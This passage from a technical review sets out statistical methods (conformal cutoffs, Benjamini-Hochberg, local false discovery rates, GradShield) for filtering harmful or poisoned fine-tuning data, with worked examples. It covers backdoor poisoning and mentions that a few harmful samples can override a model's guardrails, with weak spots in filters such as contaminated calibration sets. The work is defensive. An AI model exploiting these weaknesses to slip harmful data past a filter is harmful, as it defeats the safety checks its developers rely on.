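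On ordinary test data, the method keeps the average error within the chosen limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

The guarantee relies on the condition that more caution never raises the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$. The share of flags that are wrong doesn't meet the condition, because raising a cutoff can increase or decrease that share. Developers who want to limit it use other tools, such as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. One workaround is to replace the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or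 any more cautious one, but this helps only if the original loss nearly met the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bases the guarantee on a more general condition, stability, which roughly means that one extra calibration item should barely change the chosen setting.

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) use conformal risk control while a language model is writing its answer. Their filter blocks a possible next token when a classifier predicts too low a chance that the finished answer will be safe. They calibrate the threshold on held-out safe answers to limit how often the filter interferes with an answer that would have been safe anyway. This is the same kind of limit on false positives, but applied to a model's output rather than its training data.

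### Two practical tests

The most detailed tests of conformal cutoffs in this kind of filter used poisoned images and phishing email. Neither involved filtering fine-tuning data for a language model, so the tests are evidence about the statistical method and its weak points, but not about how well such a filter would protect a model.

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors in image datasets before training. A backdoor attacker plants images that carry a small pattern and a false label, so that the trained model behaves normally until it sees the pattern. Lin and colleagues train a preliminary model on the suspect dataset, then add random noise to each image three times and score it by how far the model's class probabilities move. The pattern tends to keep the prediction steady, so a low score is suspicious.

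They set the cutoff using 100 clean images and an $\alpha$ of 5%. Because they round the rank up where the standard method rounds down, their bound on the false positive rate is $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$, or 6%. The table shows results for one common attack, BadNets, on balanced datasets and on versions where some classes are up to 200 times larger than others. For the last column, the calibration images had the same class imbalance as the dataset.

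| Dataset | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Clean images flagged, matched calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN** | 98.8–100% | 1.2–23.9% | 2.9–11.6% |
| **CIFAR-10** | 90.4–99.9% | 5.9–29.6% | 3.0–12.4% |
| **TinyImageNet** | 99.3–100% | 2.0–31.2% | 1.7–4.7% |
| **ImageNet10** | 84.5–96.7% | 11.6–24.6% | 7.3–13.7% |

The filter caught nearly all the poisoned images, but its false positive rate was as high as five times the bound. Chance variation in the calibration set does not explain this. With 100 calibration images, the realised rate should lie between 2.6% and 10.2% nine times in ten, and the results are averages over several runs.

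The last column suggests that mismatched class balance caused much of the excess. Another likely cause is that the preliminary model had trained on the images under inspection but not on the calibration images. Models are usually more confident about images they trained on, so clean images in the dataset would look steadier, and therefore more suspicious, than the calibration images.

A separate check by Lin and colleagues fits that explanation. When they drew both the calibration and test images from 1,000 clean images set aside beforehand, the false positive rate with 100 calibration images was between 4.0% and 5.5%. They label these figures as 95th percentiles, but the figures look more like averages, because the 95th percentile should in theory be around 10%. They also state the 6% bound as if it held for each particular calibration set. By their own proof, however, the false positive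 rate follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets, and about 44% of sets would exceed the bound.

The same problem can arise when calibrating any scorer that learns from the data it filters. For example, SAFT learns the directions it scores along from that data. Clean samples from elsewhere would not have influenced those directions, so their scores might not be comparable with those of the data being filtered.

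In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested three scorers on phishing and spam, keeping each one fixed. They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a 1% limit on false positives, and tested on about 8,000 others. One scorer was BERT, a small language model that they trained for the task. The other two were older general models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they prompted to give a probability of phishing. For comparison, they chose an ordinary threshold on a separate validation set.

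| Scorer | Ordinary threshold: false positives | Ordinary threshold: recall | Conformal: false positives | Conformal: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| **GPT-4o** | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three conformal cutoffs kept false positives under 1%, but with GPT-4o the filter missed almost half of the unwanted email. GPT-4o gave only 10 different scores and Claude only 11, while BERT gave 1,176. When many emails share a score, the filter has to flag all of them or none, so it may have to stop well short of the limit. Averaging three GPT-4o runs per email produced 105 different scores and raised recall to 73.2%, with false positives at 0.5%. Developers who ask a language model to grade fine-tuning samples from 1 to 10 are likely to have the same problem.

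The comparison with ordinary thresholds may overstate the advantage of the conformal method. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so if a threshold flagged under 1% of them, chance alone would be unlikely to raise that rate to 4% on similar emails. Either the splits differed or the ordinary threshold handled tied scores differently. For BERT, where ties matter little, the two methods performed almost equally well.

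Bista and colleagues say they do not guarantee recall, a lighter workload for reviewers, equal treatment of subgroups, or robustness to attack. They recommend rejecting a scorer if the limit on false positives lowers recall too much. They also advise collecting at least 1,000 legitimate examples, and recalibrating on new ones after any change to the scorer. For representation and gradient scores, the model being fine-tuned is part of the scorer, so the developer would have to recalibrate for each new model.

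### When new clean data look different

If a customer's clean data doesn't resemble the calibration set, the guarantee no longer applies. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate email from Enron, an energy company, and tested it on legitimate email from the SpamAssassin collection. The false positive rate was 2.1%, twice the limit. When they calibrated and tested on SpamAssassin alone, it was 1.1%, and the difference from the limit was small enough to be due to chance.

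They also show that in such cases the false positive rate is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in any event's probability between the distributions of old and new clean data. This bound is not much use in practice, because a developer with an unlabelled dataset can't measure $\varepsilon$, and the bound can be very loose. In the earlier case where list-style answers raised clean scores by one point, $\varepsilon$ for the scores is 38%, so the bound is 39%, while the actual rate is 9%.

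The calibration set can be unrepresentative from the start. Bista and colleagues point out that emails a company has confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample, because an automatic check, an analyst or a customer had to confirm them. Fine-tuning samples confirmed as clean would probably be public, in English and easy to judge, so they would not represent a hospital's clinical notes or a law firm's contracts.

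Even when the calibration set has exactly the right mixture of data, the error rate within a topic or language can be much higher than the overall rate. Suppose that 5% of the clean samples in the example are in Welsh, and that the scorer scores Welsh text 1.5 points too high. A 1% limit on the whole dataset now puts the cutoff at about 2.65. The filter flags 62 of the 495 clean Welsh samples, or 12.5%, and 38 of the other 9,405, or 0.4%. The overall rate is still 1%, so the guarantee holds. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025), which applies conformal prediction to data augmentation, notes that the standard method guarantees only overall rates and describes this as a fundamental limit. Lin and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative calibration set may also make false positive rates uneven across classes.

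Angelopoulos and colleagues address this in their textbook by calibrating each group separately. Welsh samples would then have their own cutoff of about 3.83, and their false positive rate would fall to 1%. The filter would still miss 25% of harmful Welsh samples if the scorer overrates them by 1.5 points too, but it would miss 80% if the scorer doesn't.

Separate cutoffs also need far more calibration data. In a calibration set of 1,000 samples, about 50 would be in Welsh, so the lowest possible p-value for a Welsh sample would be 1/51, or about 2%, and a filter with a 1% limit could never flag one. At that limit, each group needs at least 99 clean samples, so guarantees for 20 topics in each of 10 languages would take 19,800 samples even if they were spread evenly. A developer can't keep dividing the data until every kind of text has its own guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove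 that when a feature varies continuously, a method that guarantees its error rate at every value of that feature, for any distribution of data, can do no better than one that ignores the data. The developer has to decide in advance which few groups matter most, and the error rate may be much higher in groups they did not think of.

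## Limiting the share of flags that are wrong

A limit on the false positive rate caps the share of clean samples that are flagged. But reviewers open only the flagged samples, and customers complain only about the ones the provider removed. In the example of 10,000 samples, more than half of the flags above a cutoff of 2.33 are wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 1%. The alternative is to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the share of flags that are wrong.

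Without such a limit, a large share of the flags can be wrong. For comparison with their own filter, Choi and colleagues asked a language model whether each sample was harmful to use for fine-tuning. With Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, this removed more than half of the dataset, and they left out the result because training on the remainder would have been meaningless. At most 30% of the samples were labeled harmful, so at least 40% of the flags were wrong according to the labels.

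### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The standard way to limit the FDR is a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, usually called BH. It takes a p-value for each of $m$ samples, such as the conformal p-value that comes from ranking a new score among clean calibration scores. The developer chooses a target $\alpha$ and then:

1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$;
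2. finds the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le \alpha k/m$;
3. flags the $k$ samples with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no $k$ qualifies.

Here is the calculation for ten samples and a target of 10%.

| Rank $k$ | p-value | $\alpha k/m$ | p-value low enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05 | Yes |
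| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No |

The largest rank that qualifies is 5, so BH flags the top five samples, including the third, which failed its own comparison. BH uses the highest p-value cutoff at which the estimated share of wrong flags stays within the target. A clean sample has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less, so ten clean samples would produce at most 0.5 flags on average at that cutoff. Five samples qualify, so the estimated share is 0.5 out of five, or 10%. At a cutoff of 0.03, only two samples qualify, and the estimate is 0.3 out of two, or 15%.

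*On the Benjamini-Hochberg Method* (Ferreira and Zwinderman, 2006) gives a short proof that the procedure works when the clean samples' p-values are independent. If one clean sample's p-value were replaced with 0, BH would flag some number $r$ of samples, which depends only on the other p-values. With the sample's real p-value, BH flags it exactly when that p-value is at most $\alpha r/m$, and the total number of flags is then still $r$. This happens with probability at most $\alpha r/m$, and one wrong flag among $r$ adds $1/r$ to the share of wrong flags, so each clean sample adds at most $\alpha/m$ on average, whatever $r$ is. If $m_0$ of the samples are clean, the FDR is at most $\alpha m_0/m$.

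In the running example, a target of 10% puts the cutoff near 3.35. About 40 samples score above it, of which 4 are clean and 36 are harmful, so 64 harmful samples pass. The FDR is the expected share of flags that are wrong, and when only four wrong flags are expected, there can easily be one or seven by chance. Ferreira and Zwinderman show that the actual share is reliably close to the FDR only when there are many flags.

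Unlike the rule of removing 20% of the data, BH adapts to the number of harmful samples, even when that number is unknown. The table uses the same bell curves and a 10% target.

| Harmful samples among 10,000 | Cutoff | Harmful samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.35 | 36 | 4 | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.41 | 722 | 72 | 9% |
| 3,000 | 1.92 | 2,583 | 194 | 7% |

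With 3,000 harmful samples, BH leaves 417 in the data, while the 20% rule leaves 1,033. With only 10 harmful samples, BH would catch about one. BH requires stronger evidence to flag a sample when harmful samples are rarer.

### How many clean samples it takes

The proof above requires independent p-values, but conformal p-values that share a calibration set are not independent. If the calibration samples happen to score low, every new sample looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between any two clean p-values is $1/(n+2)$ for $n$ calibration samples. Even this small correlation can invalidate some methods. For example, Fisher's combination test pools all the p-values to test whether a dataset contains any outliers. When there are three times as many new samples as calibration samples, and both numbers are large, a version designed for a 5% false alarm rate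 has a 20.5% rate.

BH still works because the dependence is positive, meaning that whatever lowers one clean example's p-value tends to lower the others too. Wrong flags therefore tend to occur together, in datasets that also have more flags overall. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have the form of positive dependence under which BH keeps the FDR within $\alpha m_0/m$. Like the limit on false positives, this bound holds on average over calibration sets.

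Getting small enough p-values is harder, because the smallest possible conformal p-value with $n$ clean calibration samples is $1/(n+1)$. To flag 40 of 10,000 samples at a 10% target, BH needs p-values of at most 0.0004, which requires at least 2,499 calibration samples. With only 2,499, all 40 would have to score higher than every calibration sample, which happens a little under 40% of the time in the example. Otherwise, BH almost always flags nothing. With 10,000 calibration samples, it would flag nothing less than 5% of the time and catch roughly 33 harmful samples on average, close to the 36 it would catch if the developer knew the exact distribution of clean scores.

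Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, give a rule of thumb for where BH starts to work well:

$$n \approx \frac{m}{\alpha k},$$

where $k$ is the number of harmful samples that BH would reliably find if it knew the clean distribution. In the example, $k$ is around 30, which gives 3,300 calibration samples. If BH could reliably find only one, the rule would give 100,000. In their simulations, the change occurred about where the rule predicts.

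A developer who wants the guarantee to hold for 90% of calibration sets needs even more clean samples. The adjustment by Bates and colleagues raises the smallest possible p-value to about $4.6/n$, so 40 flags would require about 11,500 clean samples.

### When the "clean" set contains harmful samples

Few developers have thousands of vetted samples. If they instead set aside part of the incoming data, or an earlier batch from the same source, and assume it is clean enough, the filter can miss harmful samples. Suppose that 1% of this calibration set is harmful, the same share as in the data under test. A harmful sample then no longer stands out, because the calibration set contains its own share of equally high scores. In statistical terms, there is nothing to discover and every flag is a mistake. Lim (2026) explains in *Almost Controlled* that the FDR is then the chance of flagging anything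 at all. BH keeps that chance to 10%, so at least nine times out of ten it flags nothing, although the dataset still contains 100 harmful samples.

Much less contamination is enough to cause trouble for BH. To estimate the number of wrong flags at a cutoff, BH multiplies the size of the dataset by the share of calibration samples above that cutoff. If 0.1% of the calibration set is harmful, a tenth of the true base rate, those samples alone push the estimated share of wrong flags to about 10% at every cutoff. BH then flags something only when chance variation lowers that estimate. With half as much contamination and a very large calibration set, it would catch 27 harmful samples instead of 36. Contamination affects a fixed limit on false positives far less, since 1% contamination only reduced its catch from 75 to 63.

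In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) propose cleaning a contaminated calibration set by having a person label the 50 samples with the highest scores and remove only the true outliers. They tested this on six image datasets with a 1% limit on false positives. When 3% of the calibration set was contaminated, labelling 50 samples raised the number of outliers caught by 52%, compared with 55% for perfect cleaning. At 5% contamination, the gains were 79% and 96%.

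Two simpler-looking alternatives failed. Removing the highest-scoring samples without checking them also removed unusual clean samples, which raised the false positive rate to 2.7% at 3% contamination. Using the 50 labels to build a small, perfectly clean set caught nothing, because with at most 50 samples no p-value can be as low as 1%.

Bashari and colleagues did not test their repair with BH, but it should help in the running example. In a calibration set of 10,000 with 1% contamination, about 43 of the 50 highest scores would belong to harmful samples. Removing those would leave 57 harmful samples, all scoring below about 3.18, which is too low to affect a cutoff of 3.35. The weak point is the labelling, because a reader may well mark a sample as clean if it looks innocent but has a harmful effect in training.

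### Estimating the clean share

BH treats every sample as possibly clean, which makes it stricter than necessary when many are harmful. That is why the FDR in the earlier table fell to 7% when the target was 10%. John Storey proposed a correction in 2002 that estimates the clean share from the large p-values. Harmful samples rarely have p-values above, say, 0.5, whereas about half of clean samples do. For a chosen $\lambda$, the estimate is

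$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{1 + \#\{j : p_j > \lambda\}}{m(1-\lambda)},$$

and the developer then runs BH at a target of $\alpha/\hat\pi_0$. Positive dependence can break this version in general, but Bates and colleagues prove that it still works for conformal p-values if $\lambda$ is a multiple of $1/(n+1)$.

With 3,000 harmful samples and $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is about 0.70, which raises the working target from 10% to 14.3%. BH then catches 2,699 harmful samples instead of 2,583, and the FDR is 10%. With 100 harmful samples, the estimate is 0.99 and BH gains practically nothing. The estimate is also a poor measure of a low base rate, because chance alone moves it by about one percentage point in either direction. It therefore can't distinguish a dataset that is 1% harmful from one that is entirely clean.

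### Tests on language models

No published study appears to have used BH to filter harmful fine-tuning data. Its closest applications are in identifying which documents a model was trained on, for copyright and privacy disputes. The statistical problem is much the same, with documents known to be absent from training in place of clean samples and training documents in place of harmful ones. A rights holder who submits a list of copied works also has good reason to care what share of the list is wrong.

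*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents PTDI, a method that computes conformal p-values, multiplies them by an estimate of the share of unseen documents, and runs BH. Storey's estimate of that share tends to be too high because a few training documents also have large p-values. PTDI instead estimates the share from how dense the p-values are right next to 1, where training documents should be rarest. The proof covers only the limit of very large datasets, but the method also worked in the experiments. On WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia texts, with a 5% target and the small model Pythia-1.4B, 4.94% of PTDI's flags were wrong. A rival method that compares a model's gradients on real texts and on synthetic variants had 13.11% wrong.

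The scaling can also find many more training documents. For GPT-NeoX-20B at a 50% target, it raised the share found from 52% to 86%. But a list in which half the flags may be wrong is not much use in court or to a reviewer. At a 10% target, PTDI kept the share of wrong flags within the target but found few of the training documents. Its best result across three models and three scores was 5.9%, compared with 3.5% for Storey's version and 1.7% for plain BH.

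In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) ran plain BH at a 10% target on collections of 30 to 100 documents. In their main experiments, the average share of flags that were wrong stayed below 10%, but the share of training documents found varied widely with the quality of the score. The table shows results for collections in which half the documents came from the training data.

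| Documents | Training stage | AUC of the score | Training documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientific papers** | Pretraining | 75.5% | Under 10% |
| **Synthetic educational text** | Fine-tuning | 84.8% | Under a third |
| **Medical questions and answers** | Fine-tuning | 97.0% | About 75% |

The result in the last row is encouraging, but it is largely due to the high share of training documents. In the running example, the AUC is slightly higher, at 98%, but BH catches only 36% of harmful samples because just 1% of the data is harmful. If half were harmful, it would catch about 91%.

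Niu and colleagues also changed the mix of calibration documents for the medical data. When they included more long answers, BH flagged more training documents but also wrongly flagged more unseen ones, and the FDR rose above 10% when only a tenth of the collection came from the training data. This happened because the calibration documents, although all unseen, did not resemble the other unseen documents closely enough.

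### Correcting for differences between datasets

If the developer knows how a customer's clean data differs from the calibration set, reweighting can correct for it. Let $w(x)$ be how many times more common clean samples like $x$ are in the customer's data. A new sample $x$ with score $s$ then gets the weighted p-value

$$p = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i} w(x_i)}.$$

If answers written as lists are twice as common in the customer's data as in the calibration set, each list in the calibration set gets twice the weight. This weighting requires a larger calibration set. The smallest possible p-value for a sample with ten times the average weight is about $10/n$, so reaching 0.0004 takes about 25,000 calibration samples instead of 2,500.

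Weighting can also destroy the positive dependence that keeps BH's FDR within its target. Lim proved that the FDR can then exceed the target, although earlier experiments had suggested that it would not. In one constructed case with extreme weights, 80 calibration samples and 8 new ones, the FDR is 11.4% against a 10% target. The task in that case is to select items whose unknown outcome exceeds a threshold. Lim also searched numerically for the worst cases, including some in outlier detection, and never found an FDR above 1.52 times the target. In a simplified model of outlier detection, the main cause of the excess disappears when the largest weight is small compared with the number of calibration samples.

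This failure is probably tolerable, because a developer who aims for 10% might get 15% in a very bad case. Lim provides a stricter setting that restores the guarantee, but it needs a very large calibration set. For 1,000 new samples at a 10% target, the proved bound on the excess falls below 30% only when the number of calibration samples reaches about 380,000 times the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest.

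Getting the weights wrong is a bigger worry, because Lim's results assume that the developer knows them. In practice, the developer would estimate them by comparing the calibration set with the customer's unlabelled data, which may include the harmful samples. If those samples are mostly lists, they would inflate the estimated share of lists in the customer's clean data. The developer would then give the calibration lists too much weight, which would make the harmful lists look ordinary.

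### What a low FDR leaves in the data

The biggest objection to limiting the FDR is that a miss can do more damage than a wrong flag. Limiting the FDR does not limit misses, and a stricter target increases them.

| FDR target | Cutoff | Total flags | Wrong flags | Harmful samples missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.64 | 28 | 1 | 74 |
| 10% | 3.35 | 40 | 4 | 64 |
| 50% | 2.46 | 140 | 69 | 29 |
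| 80% | 1.83 | 423 | 335 | 12 |
| 90% | 1.42 | 865 | 771 | 6 |

A developer who wants to catch 94 of the 100 harmful samples must accept that about nine flags in ten will be wrong. This may be reasonable, since the 771 clean samples wrongly flagged are under 8% of the clean data. Leaving 64 harmful samples in the dataset is harder to defend, because Guan and colleagues did significant damage with about 20 outliers in a dataset of 2,000.

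These figures are also for a very good scorer. With the AUC of 86.5% that Reddy and colleagues measured on insecure code, BH at a 10% target would usually flag nothing, and on average it would catch fewer than one of the 100 harmful samples. The FDR alone would not reveal this problem. Ferreira and Zwinderman point out that working out how many true cases BH finds requires information about those cases. The most they can promise about the unflagged samples is that, when there are many flags, the harmful share among them is no higher than in the original data, which is too weak to guarantee safety.

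The developer can avoid this by reversing the roles, so that the guarantee covers the samples they keep. They calibrate on harmful samples, and a low p-value means that a new sample scores too low to look like one of them. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI-written labels, accepting only some and limiting the share of accepted labels that are wrong. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) also reverses the roles, ranking image-caption pairs among pairs that are probably poisoned, but it limits the miss rate.

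Suppose the developer wants at most 0.1% of the kept samples to be harmful. Plain BH would keep only about 3,400 of the 9,900 clean samples, because it allows for the whole dataset being harmful. It would also need about 2,900 labelled harmful samples. Storey's correction estimates that about 1.3% of the data is harmful, which moves the cutoff to about 1.54. The filter then keeps 9,288 clean samples and 7 harmful ones. This is much closer to what a safety team wants, but about 87% of the filter's flags are wrong, and the method works only if new harmful samples resemble the labelled ones.

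Limiting the FDR makes more sense when each flag has consequences of its own, for example when a person has to read it or when the provider rejects a customer's file because of it. Even then, the limit applies to the flags as a group. Suppose someone adds 1,000 blatantly toxic samples to the running example that all score far above the rest. These produce 1,000 correct flags, so BH allows more wrong ones, and the cutoff falls from 3.35 to about 2.30. The overall FDR is still within 10%, but of the roughly 182 flags on the original samples, 106 are wrong. A customer who knows only that the filter flagged one of the original samples should put the chance of a mistake at about 58%, not 10%.

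## Estimating how likely each sample is to be harmful and weighing the costs

To decide whether to remove a sample, a developer needs the probability that this sample is harmful, which the FDR can't provide. With an estimate of that probability for every sample, the developer could set the cutoff by comparing how bad it would be to remove a clean sample with how bad it would be to keep a harmful one.

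### The two-groups model

The estimate starts from a simple description of the data. Every sample is either clean or harmful, each group has its own distribution of scores, and the developer sees only the mixture. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $f_0$ the density of clean scores and $f_1$ the density of harmful scores, the density of all scores is

$$f(s) = (1-\pi)\,f_0(s) + \pi\,f_1(s).$$

Statisticians call this the two-groups model and often use it in genetics. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) applies it to a study of 6,033 genes in 102 men, about half of whom had prostate cancer. Each gene's score measures how much its activity differed between the sick and healthy men, and the scores of genes unrelated to the disease should follow a standard bell curve. About 2.7 unrelated genes should have scored between 3.1 and 3.3, but 17 genes did. So roughly 16% of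 those 17 are probably unrelated to the disease, and the rest probably have something to do with it.

Efron didn't need to know how the relevant genes' scores were distributed, because the count of 17 already includes them. A developer who knows the distribution of clean scores, for example from a calibration set, could do the same with fine-tuning data.

This is an *empirical Bayes* method. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior probability, here the base rate, and updates it using the sample's score. The prior normally comes from outside the data, but empirical Bayes estimates it from the same dataset, for instance with Storey's estimate of the clean share. This works because thousands of similar samples are enough to estimate roughly how common the harmful ones are.

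### The local false discovery rate

The *local false discovery rate* is the probability that a sample with a given score is clean:

$$\text{lfdr}(s) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,f_0(s)}{f(s)}.$$

The probability of harm is one minus this. In the running example, it rises from 4% at a score of 2 to 48% at 3 and 95% at 4.

The ordinary FDR is the average of the local rate over all the flags, so near-certain flags can keep it low even when flags close to the cutoff are often wrong. When BH limits the FDR to 10% in the example, the cutoff is 3.35, and a sample that scores exactly 3.35 has a 28% chance of being clean. In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) reran Benjamini and Hochberg's original simulations with a 5% FDR target. In some settings, the flag closest to the cutoff was wrong more than 30% of the time.

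It makes sense to give a sample a probability of being harmful, even though the sample either is harmful or isn't. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) shows that in a large dataset whose scores are not too strongly dependent, the local false discovery rate at a score is close to the actual share of clean samples among those with nearly the same score.

The two rates can also be used together. Efron, in *Rejoinder* (2008), endorses using the FDR to choose what to flag and the local rate to show how certain each flag is. A provider could then tell a customer that one flagged sample is 95% likely to be harmful and another only 72%.

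### Setting the cutoff from the costs

Let $C$ be the cost of removing a clean sample and $M$ the cost of missing a harmful one. If a sample has probability $p$ of being harmful, removing it costs $(1-p)C$ on average and keeping it costs $pM$. Removing it is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+M}.$$

To weigh the two kinds of error, the developer only needs to decide how many times worse it is to miss a harmful sample than to remove a clean one. If the two are equally bad, the developer should remove every sample that is more likely than not to be harmful. In the running example, this puts the cutoff at 3.03, which flags 49 harmful samples and 12 clean ones. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrong removal, the developer should remove every sample with more than a 4.8% chance of being harmful. This lowers the cutoff to 2.03, which flags 83 harmful samples and 208 clean ones.

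Efron reports a gene only if its local false discovery rate is at most 20%, which treats a false lead as four times as bad as a miss. That may suit a laboratory that has to pay for follow-up experiments, but a safety team would presumably consider it worse to miss a harmful sample than to remove a harmless one.

Any cutoff is the best one for some ratio of costs, so we can also use the rule in reverse to find the ratio for a given cutoff. The table gives that ratio for several ways of setting the cutoff in the running example.

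| How the developer sets the cutoff | Cutoff | Probability of harm at the cutoff | Cost of a miss, in wrong removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH with a 10% target | 3.35 | 72% | 0.4 |
| Equal costs | 3.03 | 50% | 1 |
| False positive rate of 1% | 2.33 | 11% | 8 |
| Misses 20 times as costly | 2.03 | 4.8% | 20 |
| Miss rate of 5% | 1.36 | 0.7% | 150 |
| Removing the top 20% | 0.87 | 0.15% | 650 |

A developer who limits the FDR to 10% acts as if a wrong removal were about 2.6 times as bad as a miss, and one who removes the top 20% acts as if a miss were 650 times as bad as a wrong removal. Few developers would choose either ratio if asked directly.

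Using the break-even probability as the BH target doesn't work either. With equal costs, the target would be 50%, and BH would miss 29 harmful samples and wrongly flag 69 clean ones. That is 98 mistakes, compared with 100 for no filter and 63 for the cost rule. Soloff and colleagues show that, in general, BH with this target is designed only to break even with using no filter.

The developer doesn't need to know the cost ratio precisely. If a miss actually costs 20 times as much as a wrong removal in the running example, assuming a ratio of 10 or 40 raises the total cost by only 7% or 8%. Assuming equal costs would nearly double it. Experiments that measure how wrong removals affect a model should therefore be useful even if their results are rough.

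A more serious problem is that the rule assumes the hundredth missed sample does as much damage as the first. This is doubtful, because the attacks Stanford HAI described needed only a few samples to override guardrails.

The rule can also take account of information other than the score, such as a sample's source. In the running example, where 1% of samples are harmful, a sample that scores 2.33 has an 11% chance of being harmful. If it comes from a source where 10% of samples are harmful, the chance rises to 57%. Efron gives a formula for this adjustment.

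The best rule isn't always a cutoff. Cai (2008), in *Comment*, points out that when the scores of the cases of interest cluster in a narrow range, the most extreme scores may all belong to ordinary cases. A filter based on the local rate, unlike one based on p-values, could then remove samples with middling scores and keep some with higher ones.

### A guarantee without fitting curves

The calculations above use the true distributions, which a developer would have to estimate. Soloff and colleagues offer a way to avoid fitting them, the *support line procedure*. It sorts the p-values of the $m$ samples, as BH does, and flags the $k$ smallest, where $k$ minimises

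$$p_{(k)} - \ell\,\frac{k}{m}, \qquad \ell = \frac{M}{C+M}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the highest acceptable probability that a flagged sample is clean. If no $k$ gives a negative value, the procedure flags nothing.

The earlier BH calculation used ten p-values, beginning with 0.002, 0.008, 0.034, 0.037 and 0.046. For the same p-values with $\ell$ at 10%, the expression is $-0.012$ for two flags and $-0.004$ for five, so the procedure flags two samples where BH flagged five. With equal costs, $\ell$ is 50% and the procedure flags five.

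Soloff and colleagues prove that the last flag is wrong with probability exactly $(1-\pi)\ell$ if the p-values are independent and those of clean samples are uniform. If smaller p-values always mean stronger evidence of harm, the other flags are at least as reliable as the last. When a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrong removal, $\ell$ is 95%, the probability of being clean at which removing a sample and keeping it have the same expected loss.

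Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are not independent, so the proof doesn't cover them. *A Local False Discovery Rate Framework for Compound p-values* (2026) extends the result to weakly dependent p-values, but only in the limit of large datasets. The procedure is also fairly imprecise. The typical gap between the local rate at its cutoff and the intended rate shrinks only with the cube root of the number of samples, so halving the gap takes about eight times as much data.

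### GradShield

The fine-tuning filter that comes closest to this approach is GradShield, by Hu and colleagues. They define a sample's harmfulness by leaving it out: it is the amount by which the trained model's safety would improve, on average, if the developer trained on everything except that sample. Measuring this directly would take a separate set of training runs for every sample, so they approximate it. If $S$ is a measure of the model's safety, $\ell(x)$ the loss on sample $x$, $\eta$ the learning rate and $g$ the optimiser's adjustment to the gradient, the harmfulness of $x$ is approximately

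$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\langle g(\nabla \ell(x)),\, \nabla S \big\rangle .$$

Like other influence scores, the product estimates the effect of one training step on $x$, here the reduction in safety. That step also changes each later step by an amount of order $\eta^2$. Over $n$ steps these changes add up to order $n\eta^2$, so the approximation is most accurate for short runs with a low learning rate.

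Hu and colleagues simplify this further by computing the gradients only once, on the model before fine-tuning. This also avoids a problem with leaving out one sample at a time, where removing a harmful sample makes little difference if the others have already made the model unsafe. They measure safety by how strongly the model favours "I" (as in "I cannot") over "Sure" as the first word of its response to a single harmful request. Scores from one request correlated at 0.92 with the average over nine others. Scoring a dataset takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning.

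The score requires a safe starting model. When Hu and colleagues computed it with models already trained on harmful data, fine-tuning on the filtered datasets produced harmful models.

GradShield sets the cutoff in these steps:

1. The provider fine-tunes on all the data and tests the result. If the model is safe enough, the provider releases it without filtering anything.
2. Otherwise, GradShield scores every sample, then fits both a single bell curve and a mixture of two to the scores.
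3. If the mixture fits much better, GradShield assigns each sample to one of the two groups and puts the cutoff at the highest score in the lower group. If not, it uses the mean plus two standard deviations.
4. The provider trains a new model on the samples below the cutoff and tests both its safety and its usefulness. If it is unsafe, GradShield refits the curves to the remaining samples to find a lower cutoff. If it is safe but not useful enough, GradShield raises the cutoff.
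5. If no cutoff passes both tests within a set number of attempts, the provider rejects the job.

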